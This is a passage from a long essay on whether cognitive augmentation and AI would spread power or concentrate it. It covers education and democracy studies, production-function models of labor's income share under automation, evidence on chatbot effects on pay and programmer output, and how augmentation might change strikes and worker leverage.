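A few decades may be too short to see the effect, and average years of schooling may be the wrong measure. *On the Distribution of Education and Democracy* (Castelló-Climent, 2008) found that democracy did tend to follow when education reached most of the population. That result favors augmenting many people over augmenting a small elite.

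Autocrats have often wanted their subjects to go to school. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), Paglayan compiled data on 109 countries over 200 years. On average, governments began controlling primary schooling about a century before their countries became democratic. In three quarters of the countries that democratized, most children could already attend primary school. Rulers could use schools to teach loyalty as well as reading. A government or company that controlled what an AI told its users might likewise be happy for everyone to have one.

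An experiment in Kenya separates the effects of education from those of government and wealth. A charity offered scholarships to girls with high exam scores in randomly chosen schools, which raised test scores and led more girls to attend secondary school. Friedman, Kremer, Miguel and Thornton surveyed the young women several years later (*Education as Liberation?*, 2016). Those from the chosen schools knew more about politics, were less willing to accept domestic violence and were more likely to question political authority than those from the other schools. But they didn't feel more able to influence politics, participate more in community groups or express more intention to vote. They were still young, however, and few people that age have much political influence anywhere.

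Other studies do find effects on political participation. *Does Education Improve Citizenship?* (Milligan, Moretti and Oreopoulos, 2004) used changes in the minimum school-leaving age to estimate the effect of additional schooling. The extra schooling made people more likely to vote in the United States but not in Britain. Lindgren, Oskarsson and Dawes (2017) studied a Swedish reform that lengthened compulsory schooling and separated pupils by ability at a later age. After the reform, family background mattered less for who ran for office.

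The political system can reverse the effect. *Deliberate Disengagement* (Croke, Grossman and colleagues, 2016) found that Zimbabweans who got more schooling after independence were less likely to vote, contact politicians or attend community meetings. This pattern faded after a more competitive election in 2008. The paper's explanation is that educated people saw little point in taking part in elections that the ruling party was bound to win. Augmented citizens could also see little point in taking part in politics under a government they couldn't remove.

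The largest effects appear where education was rare. In *Education and Human Capital Externalities*, Wantchekon, Klašnja and Novta (2015) traced the first pupils at the earliest schools in parts of colonial Benin. These pupils had higher living standards than their neighbors and were much more likely to campaign for a party or join one. Their children also did better. Even uneducated families in villages with a school benefited, partly through educated relatives. The pupils had a skill their neighbors needed, because almost nobody else in those villages could read a government document.

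### When everyone improves

Benin's first pupils would have had a smaller advantage if every child had gone to school at once. In *Education and Democratic Citizenship in America* (1996), Nie, Junn and Stehlik-Barry argue that more education makes people more knowledgeable and tolerant however much their neighbors have, but that access to influential people depends on having more education than others, because only so many people can be close to the center of a social network.

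Their theory helps explain why Americans didn't vote more as they became more educated. At any given time, graduates vote more than other people. But between 1960 and 1996, the share of adults with a college degree roughly tripled while turnout in presidential elections fell from about 64 to 52 percent of eligible voters. Turnout recovered to about 67 percent in 2020, so education isn't the only influence.

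Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, estimated that average test scores rose similarly, by nearly three IQ points a decade over the century to 2013. The rise has since slowed or reversed in some rich countries. Jokela (2017) found that cognitive scores among about 420,000 Finnish men rose by 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations across 15 birth years.

The Finnish military grades its recruits from 1 to 9, with 5 meant as the average. By the mid-1990s the average had risen to 5.87, so the military apparently changed the scale. According to Terviö, the average was 5.17 the next year, although recruits were still answering more questions correctly. A young man could therefore get a lower grade than his older brother had for the same answers. Universities and employers do much the same when they raise their standards because applicants have improved.

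If everyone else gains half a standard deviation, a person of average ability who doesn't improve falls from the 50th percentile to about the 31st. The economist Fred Hirsch described this kind of contest in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), writing that "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." The prospect of falling behind gives people a reason to accept augmentation even if they dislike it, and makes it harder to give up later.

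People can still gain a great deal when everyone's abilities improve. In Finland, personality scores rose along with cognitive scores, and Jokela estimates that the change in personality alone was worth about 12 percent in earnings. But these gains did not increase the number of seats in Finland's parliament, which has been 200 since 1907.

The rise in scores didn't prevent wealth from becoming more concentrated, either. The richest 1 percent of American households held about 23 percent of the nation's wealth in 1989 and 31 percent in 2024, according to Federal Reserve data. Taxes, technology and trade also changed over that period, and wealth might have become even more concentrated without the rise in scores, so the figures don't show that intelligence is useless to ordinary people.

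### An advantage outside the normal range

Neural links might one day produce differences in mental ability much larger than any among people today. If the Swedish pattern held for someone five standard deviations above average, that person would have about a 1 in 430 chance of a seat in parliament. This estimate is very unreliable because fewer than one person in three million scores that high, and data on ordinary people can't settle how someone so far outside the normal range would do. Such a person might win every debate, fail to appeal to voters, or start a company instead.

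The most dramatic example of ability leading to power is humans' control of chimpanzees' forests. Humans had no legal title to the land at first, but their intelligence let them make the tools and institutions through which they now own it. On this view, ownership matters only among beings of roughly similar ability, and a large enough advantage in ability would eventually bring ownership.

Much of humanity's advantage comes from knowledge that people share and build on over generations. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved where local people lived comfortably. The explorers had ordinary human brains but did not know how to find and prepare the local food. A single augmented person might likewise need other people's knowledge, tools and cooperation to turn her intelligence into power.

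Studies that follow talented children into adulthood avoid looking only at people who have already succeeded. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) followed 1,650 Americans who had tested in the top 1 percent for mathematical ability at about age 13. Four decades later, 4.1 percent had tenure at major research universities and 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. Although few in the group reached these positions, the rates were many times higher than for Americans as a whole.

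Antonakis and colleagues also cite evidence that people in the top 1 percent of ability are heavily overrepresented among Fortune 500 chief executives. That research measures ability largely by which colleges the executives attended, but college attendance also depends on money. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were more than twice as likely as middle-class children with the same test scores to attend America's most elite colleges.

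Anthropic's founders are a better example. When they left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, they owned no data centers. They had rare skills and a reputation that persuaded investors to fund compute, and by 2026 the seven founders had a majority of the general vote in one of the world's leading AI companies. Ability gave them control over capital that others had supplied. Defenders of the ownership claim can reply that the founders gained lasting power only by turning their ability into voting rights, and that they still depend on Amazon and Google for compute.

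Their skills were also scarce, and the owners of the data centers couldn't easily do the work without them. A person who gets her ability from a rented AI might have an advantage over her neighbors but not over the company that owns the AI, which can run the same model more cheaply. To gain one over the company, she would need to contribute something the AI lacks, such as unusual judgment, trusted relationships or knowledge of her trade.

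A temporary advantage could still have lasting effects. If a few thousand people got powerful neural links five years before everyone else, they could use those years to buy shares, found companies and win elections. They would keep their gains after others caught up, and could pass some of them on, as Benin's first pupils did. This is a strong argument that augmentation could bring power, but that power would go to early users rather than to the millions of equals in Musk's original vision.

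### Thinking together

Michael Mann argued that the many obey the few because the many lack an organization of their own. Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer (2007) apply a similar idea to education in *Why Does Democracy Need Education?* A dictator can reward a small group of supporters generously, while each citizen gains little from defending a democracy and may leave the job to others. They argue that schooling makes people more willing to help defend it by teaching them to communicate and work together. If so, a neural link's effect on cooperation may matter more than its effect on each person's reasoning.

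Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much individual intelligence affects a group's performance. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave shared tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Members' average intelligence was only weakly related to how well their group did. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, tested 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences in performance between groups.

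A later analysis, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), covered more than 5,000 people and found that how groups worked together mattered more than their members' skill. It is the largest of the three studies, though Woolley co-wrote it. Solving puzzles in a small group is also much easier than organizing a strike or a political party, where people have to take risks without knowing how many others will join them.

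Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied coordination on that scale in *Social Media and Protest Participation*. VK, a Russian social network, had spread earlier in the home cities of its founder's fellow students, which let the researchers separate its effects from other differences between cities. During the 2011 protests, a 10 percent increase in the share of residents using VK raised the number of protesters by 19 percent. Support for the government was, if anything, higher where more people used VK, so the network hadn't turned its users against the government. It seems to have helped people who already wanted to protest find one another and agree on a time and place.

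These protesters needed VK but did not need to become more intelligent. Its founder, Pavel Durov, said that in December 2013 Russia's security service demanded personal data on Ukrainian protest organizers and that he refused. He sold his shares, lost his job as chief executive in April 2014 and left Russia. In 2021, companies linked to the state-controlled gas producer Gazprom took control of VK.

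## Who keeps the gains when AI makes workers more productive

When AI makes a worker more productive, the gains can go to her, her employer, the AI's owner or her customers. In studies so far, AI has greatly increased some workers' output but had little effect on their pay. In the longer run, the split depends mainly on whether AI is useful only alongside people or can replace them.

### Labor and capital

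Economists often model production as a combination of capital and labor:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × (AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and data centers, and L is the number of workers. A is how much each worker can do, so a neural link that made everyone twice as productive would double A. The number a sets the weight of capital, and ρ sets how easily capital and labor can replace each other.

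The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which producers raise the ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital. Capital and labor are substitutes when σ is above 1 (ρ is positive) and complements when it is below 1 (ρ is negative). For example, hammers and hands are complements because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands.

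In a competitive market, a worker earns the amount by which one more worker would raise output, and a machine earns its owner the equivalent amount. Multiplying by the number of workers gives a total labor income of (1 − a)(AL)^ρ Y^(1−ρ). Capital income is aK^ρ Y^(1−ρ). Dividing one by the other leaves

labor income / capital income = ((1 − a)/a) × (AL/K)^ρ

Suppose a and ρ are both 0.5, and labor and capital start with equal shares. If augmentation then doubles A while capital grows sixteenfold, AL/K falls to one eighth, and the square root of that is about 0.35. Workers get 35 cents for every dollar that goes to capital, so their share of income falls from 50 to 26 percent.

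Workers are still much richer than before, because output has risen more than sevenfold and their pay has nearly quadrupled. But the owners' income has risen almost elevenfold, so they can more easily outbid workers for things both groups want, such as land or time on the best AI models.

The result changes if capital and labor are complements, or if capital grows more slowly:

| What changes | Labor share, substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | Pay, substitutes | Labor share, complements (ρ = −1) | Pay, complements |
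|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doubles, K stays the same | 59% | 1.7 times | 33% | 0.9 times |
| A and K both double | 50% | 2 times | 50% | 2 times |
| A doubles, K grows sixteenfold | 26% | 3.8 times | 89% | 6.3 times |

When capital and labor are substitutes, augmentation raises labor's share of income if it makes effective labor (AL) grow faster than capital. When they are complements, labor's share rises only if capital grows faster than effective labor. In that case, augmenting workers without adding capital lets them do more work but gives them no more equipment to do it with, and in this example their pay falls slightly.

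Capital and labor seem to have been complements for most of history. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital hasn't been highly substitutable for labor in the United States. Trammell and Patel think this is why wages rose as the rich accumulated machines.

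In the formula, an AI model raises A when a lawyer uses it to draft contracts faster, but it is part of K when her firm has it draft the contracts without her.

### Subtracting the rent

The formula gives workers' wages before they pay for the augmentation. Suppose each worker in the first example started on $50,000 a year. After augmentation and the growth in capital, she earns about $191,000. If capital had grown but nobody had been augmented, she would have earned $125,000, so augmentation seems to be worth about $66,000 a year to her.

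A monopolist could charge more than that. A worker who refuses augmentation when all her colleagues have it does half as much as they do and earns half as much, about $96,000 a year. The AI's owner could therefore charge a worker almost $96,000 a year before she would refuse, leaving her with about $96,000, less than if the augmentation had never existed. After workers paid this rent, labor's share would be 13 percent.

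Competition keeps current prices far below that. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's most capable generally available model costs $40 per million tokens it writes, $8 per million it reads, and $0.20 per million it rereads from storage. Suppose an assistant writes 35 tokens a second for eight hours and reads 25 tokens for each one it writes. If nearly all the reading is rereading, the assistant costs about $45 a day, or $11,000 a working year. The worker would keep $180,000, and labor's share after rent would be about 25 percent.

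Often the employer, rather than the worker, pays for access to AI. This saves the worker the fee, but her employer then holds the account, can cancel it, and decides how much of the productivity gain goes into her salary.

### If AI can do every job

In the long run AI might be able to replace people completely. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy where AI can do any useful work if it has enough compute, and where compute keeps growing. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. For each kind of work,

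work done = L + Q/α

where L is human labor, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of labor.

The cost of the AI compute that could do a worker's job puts a ceiling on her wage. Suppose it takes five chips to do an accountant's job as well as she does, and each chip rents for $2 an hour. No employer would pay her more than $10 an hour. But her work would still have value, because hiring her would free five chips for something else.

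Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, is supplementary. He shows that AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, because the number of people doing it can't keep up with the growth of compute. If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

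Y = c × (Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's total compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everyone's work, and c is output per unit of compute. Labor's share is H/(Q + H). It is 50 percent when Q equals H and 1 percent when Q is 99 times as large. Supplementary work doesn't prevent this decline, because its wages have a similar ceiling.

Cognitive augmentation could raise H by making people's work harder to replicate. But if the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, doubling H would delay the fall in labor's share by less than eight months. A neural link that only gave people access to rented AI wouldn't raise H, because that compute is already part of Q and its owner gets the income.

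Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. He reasons that some of them could set up a zone without AI and keep producing as they did before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least what they could make there. The argument is weaker if they need land and energy, since AI companies could outbid them for both. Restrepo recognizes this problem but expects AI to increase the supply of such resources.

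In his model, some workers can lose even when total wages rise. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can automate a task all at once. A worker who loses their last remaining task this way takes a sudden pay cut. For now, the shortage of compute favors gradual automation.

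Trammell and Patel likewise expect nearly all income to go to capital after full automation, because robots would stay useful no matter how many there were. People's incomes would then depend on what they owned. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently more than 0.9 for publicly traded stock. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock. Poorer families who own anything mostly own houses, which would contribute little to an automated economy.

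According to the essay, if governments didn't redistribute, most of such a world would end up belonging to the people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of investment risk and commit their heirs to do the same. Intelligence isn't among these traits, and Trammell and Patel expect AI to make the investment decisions, with equally good advice for everyone who has the same budget for it.

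### Why people might still be needed

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the claim that labor's share of income will fall to zero. He argues that the debate mixes up separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters because owners have to spend part of their income on replacements. If capital owners get 74 of every 100 dollars but spend 30 replacing old chips, 70 dollars are left, and workers' 26 dollars are 37 percent of that.

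Trammell and Patel accept that if AI remained dependent on human labor for some important goods, demand for workers could soar and labor's share of income could rise. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) considers whether any tasks will remain for people. Some may always remain if human tasks can be endlessly complex, but if the brain's limited computing power limits their complexity, automation can eventually reach them all.

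Physical work may be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that things people find easy, like walking through a cluttered room, can take far more computation than things they find hard, like algebra. If essential physical tasks are expensive enough to automate, people could go on doing them for a long time and keep a positive share of income. But robotics is improving quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a test of robot control in simulation, up from 27.6 percent for the previous version.

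Customers might also insist that a person do the work. People still pay to watch human chess players, although software beats all of them. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether a patient would refuse a tireless AI that combined the skills of the world's best therapists. Some patients would, and if no amount of AI could satisfy them, his ceiling on wages wouldn't apply to their therapists, whose fees could rise as their patients got richer.

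These are reasonable grounds for expecting human work to keep some value, but they give little support to the merger argument. A link to a language model probably wouldn't help a plumber fit a pipe, and a patient who insists on a human therapist may not want one whose replies come from an AI.

### What has happened to pay

The best evidence on pay comes from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect early, including accounting, teaching and software development. The study linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared how pay changed for people who did and didn't use chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effect on earnings was indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 2 percent.

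The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Slow wage setting doesn't seem to explain it, because most of these workers negotiate pay every year. A more plausible explanation is that the time savings were often small, and that knowing how to use a tool open to everyone gave workers little bargaining power. Eighty-five percent of users said they put the time they saved into other work tasks.

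Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. AI may have helped them get better jobs, but ambitious people may also be quicker to try new tools and to change jobs. The study can't show whether employers kept the gains, because its data on company finances stop in 2022. Its pay data end in December 2024, before AI agents became common.

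Across the US economy, workers received 52.8 percent of business income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. They received 63.9 percent in early 2000. The share fell again in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 2.9 percent, according to FRED's *Business Sector*.

AI probably isn't the main cause of the fall in workers' share of US income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was already down to between 54 and 57 percent for most of the period since 2010. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, capital spending and cautious hiring (Shopifreaks, *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%*, 2026). Pay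 rose 2.6 percent but was flat or slightly down after inflation.

Higher tariffs also make labor's share look smaller in the official figure, because customs duties count as part of business income but go to neither workers nor owners. After removing such taxes, Haver Analytics concluded that an AI-driven decline "hasn't happened yet", though its data end in the first quarter of 2026.

### More code, but not much more software

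AI has changed programmers' output far more than Danish workers' pay. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The company reached that goal in ten months. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept rising with practice. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise.

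The study measured output, not pay, so it doesn't show what the developers got in return. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, which gave them more work to check. He and colleagues also note that another company, Coinbase, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools, which made augmentation a condition of keeping their jobs.

Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. AI tools led developers to save 180 percent more code changes, work on 50 percent more projects, and finish 30 percent more releases. App stores received more new apps, but use of new apps didn't increase.

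Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (ρ = −3) between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. With equal weights in the formula above, even unlimited AI output would raise final output by only 26 percent if human effort stayed the same.

When tasks are strong complements, the people who do the bottleneck task should benefit, since their work becomes scarcer and more valuable. But employers then have more reason to automate that task. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

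It is less clear which workers benefit most. He and colleagues found similar gains at every level of seniority. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers in which less experienced programmers used AI most, but only experienced ones became more productive. That study covers up to the end of 2024, when the tools needed more supervision.

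People who own their business don't have to ask an employer for a share of the gains. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen Kenyan entrepreneurs an assistant based on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The experiment found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. Equal access to the AI therefore seems to have widened the gap between them. Newer models may give struggling owners advice that is harder to misuse.

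### Work that AI can do alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can replace a freelancer completely. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already finished, such as animations, building designs and data analyses. Half had taken at least 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the original.

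In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, more than double the previous version's score.

When the AI's work is good enough, its price limits what a freelancer can charge, much as in Restrepo's model. At Anthropic's prices, $200 buys five million output tokens, not counting input. The index leaves out physical work and projects that require talking to the client, so it overstates how much of all work AI can do. On the three fifths of the projects where the AI's work isn't good enough, a freelancer who uses AI may do very well for a while, because she finishes faster than rivals without it and the client can't yet get the work done by AI alone.

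### Is a person with AI better than AI alone?

A worker's advantage will last only if she and the AI together do better work than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a review of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI beat people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. When the person was better than the AI, the two together beat the person alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

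In a bird identification task, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent, according to MIT Sloan. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers behind the review, suggests that people who are better at a task can probably also tell when to trust the AI. By contrast, GPT-4 by itself scored 92 percent on diagnostic reasoning, but doctors who used it scored 76 percent, epocrates reports.

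Combining an AI's forecasts with those of a less accurate person can make them worse. Suppose the AI is typically off by 1 and the person by 2, and their mistakes are unrelated. The average of the two forecasts has a squared error of (1² + 2²)/4 = 1.25, compared with 1 for the AI alone. Giving the AI 80 percent of the weight lowers the squared error to 0.8, so the person helps if both know how much to trust her. But if the AI improves until her typical error is ten times its own, even the best weighting gives a squared error only 1 percent lower than the AI's alone.

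The person helps even less if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested current models on real forecasting questions and found that their errors didn't differ from people's in the way needed for a gain from combining the two. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items, and combining their judgments improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

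Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, they conclude from 35,613 judgments by 416 people that people and AI still differ enough for a good combination to outperform either alone. But the methods they tried added little on average, and people who had help from the AI corrected its errors less often. A neural link that made the AI's ideas feel like the user's own, as Urban imagined, could make those errors even harder to notice.

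*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a window in which AI is good enough to help a person but not yet to replace her. The window is narrower when the person and the AI know mostly the same things. Chess is already past this window. Teams of people and computers once played better than computers alone, but now people only hinder the computers, according to UX Tigers.

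Most jobs have no agreed goal like checkmate, so someone has to decide what the work should achieve. In the Remote Labor Index, a person had already decided this and written the instructions. A worker who understands what clients want, or who can take legal responsibility for the result, may stay useful after the AI surpasses her at everything else. But a client who can explain clearly what he wants may not need her to work it out for him.

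## Whether augmented workers gain leverage by withholding work

Workers who can't win higher pay individually can try to bargain as a group by refusing to work. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, Wright (2000) distinguishes two kinds of power they might use. Structural power comes from a worker's position in the economy, for example when labor is scarce or when a whole industry depends on a few people. Associational power comes from organizing, through unions, parties or seats on a company's board.

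A crane operator at a busy port has structural power because ships can't unload without her. She has associational power if the other operators will stop when she does. A neural link might change her structural power by making her harder or easier to replace, but she would still have to organize with the other operators.

A strike is most likely to succeed if the stoppage is costly, the employer has few substitutes, the strikers stick together, and they can afford to hold out. Recent disputes have ended very differently:

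| Dispute | Workers | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | About 13,000 | Two days until the dismissals | The government fired more than 11,000 and their union collapsed |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | About 11,500 | 148 days | Better pay and limits on AI |
| US East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2024 | About 45,000 | Three days | A 62 percent raise over six years |
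| Samsung Electronics, 2026 | Members of its largest union | Deal reached the day before the strike | Large bonuses for memory chip workers |

### What a stoppage costs

The dockworkers closed three dozen ports from Maine to Texas, and analysts at JPMorgan estimated that this could cost the US economy up to $5 billion a day. Their employers had offered a raise of about 50 percent and soon increased the offer to 62 percent. The dockworkers had power mostly because ships had few other places to unload.

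Augmentation can raise or lower what a strike costs the employer. Suppose a designer produces work worth 100 a day, and her employer loses all of it when she strikes. A neural link then raises her output to 200, but the employer's AI can produce work worth 150 without her. Her strike now costs the employer only 50 a day, so her leverage has halved even though her output has doubled. If the AI could produce nothing without her, her strike would cost 200 a day and her leverage would double.

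An employer can also use AI to prepare for a strike. A software company could have its AI finish several months of updates before a labor contract expires, then release them while its programmers are on strike. A port operator can't work ahead in this way, because it can't unload ships before they arrive.

### Replacing the strikers

The Federal Aviation Administration had prepared substitutes for the striking air traffic controllers, whose structural power had seemed enormous. It used about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who stayed at work and 900 military controllers, and cut flights to the number they could handle. The airline pilots kept flying, and within days most scheduled flights were running again. The strike was also illegal, because federal employees may not strike, and President Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return. Rebuilding the workforce took years, which the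 government was willing to accept.

AI could make it easier for a few people to cover for many. Let p be the share of workers on strike, and A the number of times her usual output that each remaining worker can manage in an emergency. The strike reduces total output only if

(1 − p) × A < 1, or p > 1 − 1/A

If workers who don't strike can double their output, more than half the staff must strike to reduce total output. If they can do ten times as much, more than 90 percent must strike. The share is higher still when AI does some of the work alone. If AI takes over half the work and the remaining workers can double their output, more than 75 percent must strike.

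This calculation assumes that the company has spare capacity. If it has already cut its staff to match their higher output, the remaining workers can't take on much more work, and a strike by a handful of them might halt operations. So augmentation could weaken a large workforce but give power to the few who keep their jobs.

Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that AI has already eroded the great leverage tech workers had a few years ago. AI is probably only part of the reason, because hiring also depends on interest rates and on how many programmers companies took on during the pandemic.

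### Staying together

Samsung is one of the three main makers of memory for AI chips, and its largest union wanted a bigger share of the chip division's profit (Chandran and Popko, 2026, *Who corners AI profits?*). In April the union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, said an 18-day strike would cost the company 18 trillion won (roughly $12 billion) in operating profit. The two sides settled on May 20, a day before the strike was due, and 80 percent of voting members approved the deal (권, 2026, *최승호 삼성 노조위원장*, in Korean). Choi later told legislators that the union had not based its negotiations on a strike.

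Samsung's memory chip workers got a special bonus tied to the company's results, while workers who make phones, televisions and appliances got a one-time payment of 6 million won, about $4,000. Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) reports that some chip employees stood to receive 100 times as much as smartphone staff. About 18,000 members quit the union, which lost its majority within weeks, and two rival unions each grew to more than 20,000 members. *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback* (Lee, 2026) reports that by September the union was trying to win over workers who make other kinds of chips.

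Workers at a sister company, Samsung Biologics, also wanted to leave the group-wide union. The Korea Times' *Unionized workers of Samsung Biologics vote to leave Samsung Group United Union* (2026) reports that 96.5 percent of voters chose to leave, with turnout of about 62 percent.

The memory workers won because of where they worked, but that advantage also gave them less in common with everyone else. Unequal augmentation could divide workers in the same way. If neural links made 50 engineers in an office of 1,000 indispensable, their employer could pay those 50 very well and ignore the rest.

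Neural links could also help workers organize if the links were private. US law generally forbids employers from spying on union organizing, but a worker whose employer supplied her link would have trouble checking whether the employer was obeying the law.

### Holding out when someone else has the switch

The Hollywood writers held out for nearly five months. The actors also went on strike in July, which shut down much of the production that had continued with finished scripts. The Writers Guild had asked for improvements it valued at $429 million a year, and the studios had offered $86 million. The guild valued the final contract at $233 million, so the writers won about 43 percent of the difference between the studios' offer and their own demand.

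The contract also lets writers use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to. The company must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material, and AI can't receive credit as a writer. But the union couldn't make studios order more shows, and the number of television writing jobs fell 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, partly because the strike took up some of it.

The writers could still write when they walked out, but an augmented worker might lose much of her ability as soon as she went on strike, because her employer pays for the AI and can close the account. She would then have trouble finding temporary work at her usual level while she needed money to hold out. If she relied on the AI to organize the strike, she would lose that help too.

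When about 48,000 General Motors employees went on strike in September 2019, the company stopped paying for their health insurance almost at once. It reversed the decision nine days later, after heavy criticism. An employer that switched off strikers' neural links might face even more anger, particularly if some of them needed the links to speak. But the possibility of losing the links could be enough to discourage people from voting to strike.

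The AI supplier could also cut off workers' access, even if their employer didn't ask it to. This would matter most at an AI company, where the employer and the supplier are the same. US law bars employers from punishing people for union activity, but a case can take years. An employer may lawfully lock out its whole workforce in a contract dispute, and the law is unsettled on whether a lockout can include shutting off a device in someone's head.

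A union could protect its members by running an open-weight model for them. An all-day assistant using Kimi K2.6 would cost about $24 a day, as calculated earlier, so supplying 11,500 strikers for 148 days would cost about $41 million, or $3,550 each. The General Motors strikers received $250 a week from their union, or about $36 a day. A wealthy union could pay for this large expense, and the price is falling quickly. The plan would work only if the members' implants accepted a model the union chose.

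### OpenAI's staff and Microsoft's offer

The most successful threat to withhold work at an AI company came in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on a Friday. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI reached an agreement for Altman to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

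The employees had structural power, because few other people could do their work, and they organized almost the entire company in a weekend. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its compute, had also offered to hire all of them. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft had the people, compute and data to continue the work. Without such an offer, 700 researchers would have had to find billions of dollars' worth of chips to train another frontier model.

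The staff were also on the same side as most of the investors. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a lot of money. This makes the episode weak evidence that AI workers can defeat the owners of capital. Workers and investors together defeated a board that had legal control of the company but couldn't stop its staff or its main supplier from leaving.

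*Should You Honor an AI’s Picket Line?* (2026) cites the episode as a sign of employees' influence on management. It probably is, but a similar revolt against Microsoft itself would have needed another company willing to supply the compute.

### Why researchers are worth so much

In 2025, Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers with some of the largest pay packages any employee has ever received. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250 million after meeting Mark Zuckerberg.

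These offers make sense if a researcher can improve how a company uses an enormous amount of compute. Her value is roughly

V = C × (g − g₀)

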